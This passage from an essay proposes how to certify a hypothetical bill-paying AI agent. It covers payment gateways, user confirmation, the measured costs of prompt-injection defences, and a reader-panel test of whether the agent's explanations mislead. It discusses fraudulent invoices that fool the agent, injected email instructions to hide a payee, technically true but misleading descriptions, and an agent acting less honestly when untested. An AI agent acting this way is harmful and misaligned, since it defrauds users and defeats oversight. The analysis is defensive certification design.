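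EMVCo, the body responsible for chip card specifications, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents. It would let payment firms see what the consumer authorised the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo already recognises test laboratories and lists approved products, so a scheme for gateways could build on this work. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports on common standards for identifying agents. With these standards, a bank could learn that a request came from PayClerk, but not whether PayClerk had described the bill correctly.

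### A user who confirms the wrong payment

Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice that looks as if it came from the user's gas supplier. PayClerk treats it as genuine and writes "Gas bill, £84", and the user confirms. The token matches the payment, the gateway does what its contract requires, and the fraudster gets the money.

Aviv (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found the same gap in AP2. A payment can have valid signatures and still not reflect what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information that led to it. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes mandates as a "durable record of consent", but such a record is weak evidence that the user understood what they approved. People can be misled into approving payments without AI too. In Britain, fraudsters took about £450 million in 2024 by persuading customers to approve payments themselves.

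A better screen would help by showing the account holder's name from the bank's records, not the name PayClerk gives, and by warning users when they have never paid the account before. But users stop reading screens they see too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue and suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse.

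A certifier could test the screen on people. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a suitable experiment, in which 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an agent. Two screens contained identical facts, but one listed them by time and the other organised them around the combined consequences of the actions. For PayClerk, the certifier would mix fraudulent bills with genuine ones and count how many fraudulent bills people approved and how many genuine ones they denied. It would need more than 20 people per screen, because one person's 12 decisions are not independent.

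The certificate should state the gap openly:

> PayClerk 3.1 sends a payment only after the user's device has confirmed the same payee, amount and date. This certificate does not mean that the bill was genuine or that the user understood it.

### What outside controls cost and what they leave out

Outside controls can make an agent less useful, though the effect varies widely between sets of rules. Researchers often measure it with AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks, some containing attacks, in areas such as banking. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites results for Progent, which checks the name and details of each tool call against written rules. An agent with Progent completed 76.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 79.4% without it. When the tasks contained attacks, the agent completed more of them with Progent (61.3%) than without it (54.0%).

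Stricter rules reduce task completion far more. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies that track information through an agent. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under one policy and 33.2% under the other, compared with 83.7% for an agent with only AgentDojo's built-in defence. In tests for *AgentSys* (2026), a defence called CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 29.97% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL's own developers had reported 77%, so the choice of model and set-up evidently matters a great deal. *AgentSys* was also presenting a rival defence.

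Strict rules can also raise running costs. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a demanding security policy roughly tripled the median cost per run on two coding tasks.

PayClerk's gateway should hinder the agent less than most of these defences, because it intervenes only when money is about to move. The agent can still read any email and draft any explanation. Asking the user to confirm may even save time if it happens at the right moment. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate steps reduced task time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred it. The experiment did not test an agent that never asks, which would presumably be faster when nothing goes wrong.

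A household can confirm each of its ten bills a month, but a business with 2,000 invoices cannot and would want to give permission in advance. AP2 lets the user sign a set of limits, and the agent can later approve any purchase within them. PayClerk's user might allow up to £120 a month to the gas supplier for a year. The gateway can still enforce the limits exactly, and the user knows the permission can cost at most £1,440. But the user no longer sees each bill, so the certificate would have to state that "confirmation" includes permission given in advance. AP2 also forbids the shopping agent from approving several purchases with one such permission. PayClerk's gateway should count the purchases itself rather than rely on the model to follow this rule.

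The certificate should also give the share of bills PayClerk pays correctly and on time, so that a maker can't achieve safety by making the agent useless. It should report this figure separately from the safety results. *AgentSys* combines the two kinds of result by multiplying the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks resisted. On its figures, a defence called Spotlighting scores about 39 (59.85% of tasks completed and 64.78% of attacks resisted) and another called CaMeL scores 30. Because Spotlighting lets through about a third of the attacks, someone choosing an agent to handle their bank account could reasonably prefer CaMeL.

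The other half of the objection, that a gateway misses the main risks, is partly right. The gateway cannot stop PayClerk from forgetting the rent, sending a bank statement to a stranger or describing a bill misleadingly. The completion figure would reveal forgotten bills, and separate software could restrict where PayClerk sends files, but such software cannot decide whether a description is misleading.

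### Why no list of tests captures honesty

A certifier could start with assertions that a program can check: PayClerk states the correct payee, the correct amount and the correct due date. Suppose it writes:

> Your broadband bill is £46, payable to Northline by Friday.

Every statement is true, but the usual bill is £31, and the rest is for optional insurance. The certifier adds a rule that PayClerk must mention optional charges, and PayClerk mentions them in the last line of a long message. A length limit would fix that, but then PayClerk might leave out that the supplier changed its bank account yesterday. The certifier can keep adding rules, but each one covers only a way of misleading users that someone has already thought of.

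Whether an explanation misleads also depends on the reader. "The usual payment to Anna" is clear to a user who pays one Anna but misleading to a user who pays two. For this reason, and because many explanations of a bill would be honest, the UNIX requirement for one well-defined result does not fit.

### The honesty claim that a certifier could support

The certifier can instead measure what readers come to believe. Three people read PayClerk's explanation of a bill and separately answer five questions: who gets the money, how much in total, what for, when it is due, and whether the payment will repeat. PayClerk fails if at least two readers give the same wrong answer because of what it wrote or left out. PayClerk's mistakes count as well as its lies, so the certifier doesn't have to work out what the model intended.

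Readers also make careless mistakes. If each reader gets 1% of questions wrong, at least two of the three will be wrong on about 0.03% of questions. With five questions per bill, that affects up to 0.15% of bills, so even a perfect agent could seem to exceed a limit of one failure in 1,000 bills. Requiring at least two readers to give the same wrong answer removes some of these cases, and a second panel should check the rest before they count as failures.

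By the 3/n rule, an agent must handle about 3,000 randomly chosen bills without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. This test would often reject a good agent by chance. The certifier can allow one or two failures if it tests the agent on more bills and sets the plan in advance.

| Bills tested | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is one in 10,000 |
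|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 74% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 92% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 97% |

If each reader spends five minutes on a bill, the largest plan takes 1,575 hours of reading. At £20 an hour this costs £31,500, which a serious payment company could afford.

The bound applies to the whole population of bills and can be much weaker for part of it. If one bill in ten asks for a first payment to a new payee, a clean run of 3,000 bills contains about 300 of these, which bounds their failure rate at about 1%. Fraud is probably concentrated in these bills, so the certifier should test extra ones and publish a separate figure for them. Attackers would also write invoices to fool PayClerk. The certifier can hire experts to try this and report their results, but it cannot use those results to estimate how often future attacks would succeed.

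If PayClerk failed on two of 6,300 bills, the certificate could read:

> The authority tested PayClerk 3.1 on 6,300 household bills drawn at random from those that British users received between June and November 2026. At 95% confidence, PayClerk gives readers a false belief about the payee, total, purpose, due date or repetition of a payment on fewer than one in 1,000 such bills. This finding applies to the configuration in the Conformance Statement and expires on 5 June 2027. It gives no rate for bills written to deceive PayClerk.

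This claim is much weaker than "PayClerk does not mislead the user". It does not cover deception outside the five questions, such as falsely telling the user that they cannot change supplier. It also assumes that PayClerk behaves the same way in trials as with customers.

### The UNIX rules that would have to change

PayClerk's maker could sign the full UNIX warranty for the interface and the gateway. But it could warrant only the failure rate for honesty, and several other rules would also have to change.

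| Matter | UNIX rule | Rule for PayClerk's honesty claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The supplier runs the suites itself, before and during certification | The authority chooses secret bills and runs the trials |
| Expiry | The supplier can renew yearly on old results | The certificate ends after six months, or earlier if the model or its instructions change |
| Incident reports | The supplier reports any failure to conform | The maker reports serious cases within a day and all cases monthly |
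| Withdrawal | The supplier has months to correct a failure or stop using the mark | The authority can suspend the certificate within a day |

Incident reports are the hardest of these to get right. If PayClerk explains 200,000 bills a month, the certificate permits up to 200 failures, and it would take about 225 failures to be good evidence of a breach. Many misled users never notice, so complaints would fall far short of the true number of failures. The authority should put the same five questions to a random sample of real users each month, just after they confirm a payment. This would also show whether PayClerk explains bills less honestly when no one is testing it. A single case could still justify suspension if it was serious enough, such as PayClerk following an instruction in an email to hide the real payee.

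The gateway makes a suspension easier to enforce. It could check the authority's register before each payment and, while the honesty certificate is suspended, require the user to open the original bill before confirming. Permissions given in advance need more care, because a user may have granted one based on a misleading explanation, and the gateway would still accept it. The authority should have the power to freeze such permissions until the user has seen the original bills and confirmed again, except for payments such as rent, where a delay could do more harm than the fault.
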